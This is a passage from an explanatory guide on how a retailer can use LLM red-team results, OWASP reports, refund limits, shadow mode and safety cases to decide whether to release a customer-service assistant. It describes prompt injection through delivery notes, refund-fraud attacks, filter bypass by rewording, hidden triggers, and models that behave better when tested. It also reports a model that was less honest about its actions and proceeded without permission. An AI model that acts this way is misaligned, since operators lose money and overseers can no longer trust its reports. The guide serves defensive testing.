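OpenAI therefore owns a tool that developers use to test its models and its competitors' models. Promptfoo also publishes security reports on individual models, which a retailer might read when choosing between suppliers. There is no evidence that the purchase has influenced any result. The software remains open source, so outsiders can inspect and rerun the tests. A comparison is harder to check if its settings or judge are not public, and Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* warns that these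 choices can change the result. A retailer comparing an OpenAI model with a rival should rerun the comparison with its own prompts or use a second tool.

OWASP also has commercial ties. It accepts sponsorship from security vendors and runs a directory of AI security products with a section on red-teaming. Promptfoo's guide mentions that OWASP has listed Promptfoo as a security solution. A listing helps buyers find suppliers, but given OWASP's policy on certification, it should not count as a test result.

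### Is checklist compliance worth asking for?

The best argument for OWASP compliance is that many buyers would otherwise ask for nothing. A small retailer has neither the staff to examine a supplier's assistant nor the influence to demand a custom test. It can still ask for an OWASP report, and the supplier then has to run at least some tests and put the results in writing. If the report is false, the retailer can cite it in a dispute. Sauter adds that security managers can cite a recognised standard and explain it to colleagues, which may help them get a budget for testing. Sauter, whose employer sells the tests, also sensibly calls OWASP's guidance only one part of a security strategy.

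Compliance reports become less reliable when a clean report is the goal. Suppose one supplier charges £500 for an overnight scan and marks all ten categories as passed, while another charges £15,000, finds a way to trigger improper refunds and marks two categories "not tested". A buyer who compares only the number of passes will choose the first supplier, and the second will learn to report fewer problems. Developers can also tune a product to the published tests, which would make its results look better than they should, much as the small first set of attacks did for Maiorano's refusal filter.

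The benefits are greatest when a company would otherwise do no testing, and the harm is greatest when a passing report leads it to skip tests it would have run. The retailer can keep most of the benefit by asking for the report but not accepting "OWASP compliant" as an answer. It should ask which edition of the list the supplier used, which version of the assistant it tested, how many attempts it made in each category, what access the testers had, how they judged success and what they left out. For controls that either exist or don't, such as a spending cap, the retailer can cite AISVS requirements by number and ask for evidence that the supplier meets them.

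A supplier that tested thoroughly can answer these questions from its records in an afternoon, but one that only ran a preset may have to admit that it marked the supply chain category as covered because it had sent the same chat prompts to two versions of a model.

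## How should a red-team result decide a release?

Even if the final run against the retailer's assistant has no successful attacks and the supplier can explain how it tested, someone at the retailer still has to decide whether to release the assistant to customers, and on what terms. That decision is easier to defend if the retailer settled most of it before testing began.

### What would stop the release

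The retailer first writes down the outcomes it can't accept and the evidence it wants against each. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends doing this at the start of a project, by having the people responsible say what they cannot allow the system to do. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) list questions for red teams, including what level of risk is acceptable for each vulnerability. The retailer's answers might look like this.

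| Outcome | Limit set before testing | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's details reach an answer, a tool request or a log | None in 300 attempts | Hold the release |
| The refund service makes an improper payment | None in 60 direct requests or 300 attempts through the model | Hold the release |
| The assistant gives a wrong answer about returns | 4 of 200 questions, none of them about deadlines | Send returns questions to staff |
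| The assistant writes a rude poem | No limit | Record it |

If the 300 attempts are independent, a clean result puts the success rate below about 1 percent.

Failure limits are much less useful when they are set after the results arrive. A manager who learns of a 4 percent failure rate after the launch date is set can easily justify a limit of 5 percent. Kaur compares AI testing with drug trials, where failures such as thalidomide led to a requirement that trials be registered in advance and large enough to detect harm.

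AI developers have also had trouble proving that their safeguards are sufficient to meet their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 10 percent on this criterion. xAI had promised to keep testing and improving its resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, but the evaluators wanted details of those tests and proof in advance that the safeguards would be sufficient.

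The retailer also needs to decide what to do about everything the run didn't test. If the testers had no time for photos, the retailer can switch off photo uploads at launch. This avoids delaying the whole assistant and is safer than assuming that the text results also apply to photos.

### Weighing harm against likelihood

Under OWASP's AI Exchange rule, an application fails a test if the harm is unacceptable given how likely someone is to try the attack. This likelihood is different from the attack success rate (ASR), which measures how often the attack works when tried.

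OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers know every attack in the test set, so the likelihood of an attack is high wherever an attacker can type to the application directly. The likelihood of an indirect injection depends on whether someone can alter the data the application reads unnoticed. Any customer can write a delivery note, so the retailer should treat an attack by that route as likely. An attack through a help page is less likely because changing the page takes an employee's password.

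If an attack succeeds but triggers an alert, OWASP lets the team consider the response, including its speed, and possibly accept the risk. For example, if the retailer pays refunds overnight, an employee who sees the alert at 6 p.m. can cancel an improper refund before the money leaves. But if a stranger has already read an address, no response can undo the disclosure.

OWASP also warns teams not to dismiss a rare but severe outcome just because they seldom observed it. Suppose a refund attack works in 9 percent of attempts and costs £50 each time it succeeds. Another attack works once in 1,000 attempts but exposes the whole customer file, at a cost of £500,000. The refund attack's ASR is 90 times higher, but its average cost per attempt is £4.50, compared with £500 for the other attack.

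OWASP gives little credit to a filter that attackers can bypass by rewording their messages. Such a filter may deter people who are playing around, but an application should withstand determined attackers when the harm is severe.

Each team still has to define "unacceptable" under this rule, so two teams could reach opposite verdicts from the same log. This is another reason to set the limits first.

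### What the refund tool can lose in a day

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to assume that a model given untrusted input can output anything. Under that assumption, the retailer should ask how much money it would lose if the model made every refund request an attacker wanted.

The answer depends on the refund service. Suppose the service can pay one refund a minute, the largest order is £600, and nobody notices the theft for 24 hours. Suppose also that the attackers are a gang with 300 customer accounts, each with one order worth at least £100, and that the warehouse's check on returned goods has failed. Each row of the table adds a control to the ones above it.

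| Controls in the refund service | Calculation | Worst daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 refunds × £600 | £864,000 |
| A £100 cap on each refund | 1,440 × £100 | £144,000 |
| Refunds only on the customer's own orders, once per order | 300 × £100 | £30,000 |
| Staff approval above £50 | 300 × £50 | £15,000 |
| A £5,000 daily limit on refunds without approval | The limit itself | £5,000 |

The £100 cap alone cuts the worst loss by five-sixths, but £144,000 a day could still ruin a small shop. Tying refunds to the customer helps more, though the £30,000 figure depends on a guess about how many accounts the gang has, and with 1,000 accounts it would be £100,000. The daily limit doesn't depend on how many accounts the attackers have or how persuasive they are.

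The last two rows assume that staff reject every improper request. The gang could use 100 accounts to take the £5,000 in £50 refunds and use the other 200 to send staff requests for £100 each. If tired staff approved one in ten of those requests, the retailer would lose another £2,000.

The daily limit could also delay refunds to honest customers. If the retailer normally pays £3,500 a day in small refunds, a £5,000 limit leaves some room for busy days. But a gang that starts at midnight could use it all by morning, and customers would then have to wait for an employee. The retailer has to decide whether it prefers that delay to a larger possible loss.

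All of these limits have to be in the retailer's ordinary code, not in the system prompt.

The worst case also differs from the likely one. If attackers make 200 attempts a day, 1 percent succeed and each success costs £50, the retailer loses £100 a day. It might accept that loss, as shops accept some shoplifting. It should be less willing to accept address leaks, which no spending limit can contain. To prevent them, the order-lookup tool should return only the logged-in customer's records, so that even a completely successful attack on the model can't reveal anyone else's address.

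### Repairing and testing again

When a test fails, the retailer has to record the problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new one. Without these steps, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and don't expect the work of securing a system ever to be complete.

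Each retest should include the old attacks, new ones and ordinary requests, and the team should keep the results of every run, not only the ones that passed.

The retailer should hold the release if an unacceptable outcome remains possible and nothing outside the model contains it. If the problem is confined to one feature, the retailer can release the assistant without that feature. A full release makes sense only when the results are within the limits and someone has accepted the remaining risks by name.

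### Releasing in stages

Even a full release doesn't have to reach everyone on the first day. The 2026 survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* places a stage called shadow mode after red-teaming. In shadow mode, an AI agent receives real inputs, but the software around it blocks any action with an outside effect. The retailer's staff would keep answering customers while the assistant read the same messages and drafted replies. The software would log the assistant's refund requests without paying them.

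If 1,000 customers a day ask about returns, two weeks of shadow mode would cover 14,000 real conversations. If none of them leads to an improper refund request, the rate for similar conversations is probably below about 0.02 percent. This is weak evidence about thieves, because the sample may not include any. Customers also never see the assistant's drafts, so the trial can't show how they would react to its mistakes.

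Next, the assistant could serve 5 percent of customers, with staff approving every refund. The retailer should choose those customers from established accounts, because otherwise a thief could keep opening new accounts until one got access.

Monitoring should cover blocked requests as well as losses. If the refund service suddenly rejects 50 requests in an hour to refund other people's orders, attackers have probably learned to fool the model, even though the ledger shows no theft. An employee then needs the authority to switch off refunds immediately.

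The survey also recommends using shadow-mode records in regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything. The retailer could add 400 real requests, with personal details removed, to the past attacks it repeats after every change.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of systems with several AI agents, presents red-team results as a safety case. The table applies its five-part template to improper refunds. A defeater is a fact that would undermine the claim.

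| Part | The retailer's version |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A fooled assistant pays people who returned nothing |
| Claim | This can't cost more than £5,000 a day unless staff approve improper refunds |
| Evidence | A review of the code, direct requests to the refund service, a test of the approval step, the clean run |
| Defeaters | Another program can pay refunds outside the limit; the limit resets when the server restarts |
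| Monitoring | A daily comparison of refunds with goods received at the warehouse |

The clean run is the least important evidence for this claim, which would still hold if every attack on the model succeeded. A claim that the assistant answers questions about returns correctly would depend almost entirely on tests of the model, because no outside control corrects a wrong answer.

Kaur's calculations measure how much one piece of evidence is worth. Combining several pieces is a separate problem, partly because they can share a weakness. For example, if the model recognises tests and behaves better in all of them, a tenth clean run may add almost nothing beyond the first.

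A safety case also applies to only one deployment. *Institutional Red-Teaming* requires failure rates below stated budgets, and a new certification after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rules. Another deployment can reuse the procedure but not the numbers. A supplier's safety case for a bookshop therefore doesn't show whether the retailer's own refund service checks who owns an order.

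### A release memo

After a clean run, the retailer's decision could fit on one page.

> **Release of the customer-service assistant, version 3.2.** From 1 March, the assistant will serve 5 percent of customers, and staff will approve every refund. If it stays within the limits below for two weeks, it will serve everyone and pay refunds of up to £50 without approval. Photo uploads will stay off. Testers tried 300 times to get an improper refund, 100 times each through chat, delivery notes and product answers, and the ledger shows none. Another 300 attempts to get a stranger's address also failed, and the made-up records appeared in no answer, tool request or log. The refund service rejected all 60 improper requests sent to it directly. The assistant answered 198 of 200 policy questions correctly, and neither error concerned a deadline. If the attempts were independent, fewer than 1 percent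 of similar refund attacks would succeed, or fewer than 3 percent through any one route. Many attempts reworded the same 30 ideas, so the true limits are higher. Three of four testers found a flaw that the team had planted in a copy of the assistant. The team did not test photos, conversations in Polish or hidden triggers in the rented model. Polish speakers will go straight to staff. The retailer accepts the risk of a hidden trigger because the refund and order services enforce their limits whatever the model requests. After the first stage, the largest expected loss is £5,000 a day, plus any improper refunds that staff approve. Staff rejected all 20 in a trial, but might do worse on a busy day. The duty manager will switch off refunds if the daily limit runs out or the refund service blocks ten requests for other people's orders in an hour, and will take the whole assistant offline after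 one confirmed address leak. This approval ends on 1 June, or earlier if the model, prompt, tools or permissions change. The operations director accepted the decision. The head of testing agrees with it but would have preferred a second outside tester.

The operations director signs because refund losses come out of their department's budget. The testers can record an objection, but they don't own the risk.

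### Is red-teaming a gate, a search or "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories in which 98 percent agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. It is harder to agree on which results should stop a release.

Others hold that red-teaming can find problems but can't certify their absence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. Anthropic, quoted by Chouldechova and colleagues, has described red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluations. Kaur takes the middle position that a run of practical size that finds no failures can support a claim about common failures but not about very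 rare ones.

In a 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The researchers suggested that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside teams usually lack the power to block one. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

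A release after a bad finding isn't theatre if the developer fixed the problem first, but public reports often gave the researchers too little detail to tell. They also found that, in every case, red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism therefore applies more to what companies claimed and decided afterwards than to the red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* takes a similar view a year later and recommends tracking repairs and continuing to monitor after release.

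A bad red-team result should be enough on its own to stop a release, but a clean one should count only alongside other evidence. The strongest reason for this difference comes from Kaur. One reproduced address leak proves that the application can leak, but a clean run doesn't prove that it is safe from leaks.

### Releases that companies stopped or delayed

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes this as a rare step for a major developer. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

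The same model was less "lazy", meaning it gave up less easily on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between the two qualities. The retailer could face the same choice if a new version of its assistant resolved more complaints by paying refunds more freely. A comparison that counted only resolved complaints would rank the worse version higher.

LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Outsiders can check such a claim only if the company publishes the threshold and the model's results.

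CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company would use the delay to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The option to extend is better than a fixed launch date, but "satisfied" leaves the standard to the company's own judgement.

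Both decisions concerned models, and OpenAI's relied on internal alignment tests rather than tests against the OWASP list. No company appears to have published a comparable decision about an LLM application. A retailer that cancelled its chatbot after a bad test would have little reason to announce it, so such decisions may be more common than they appear.
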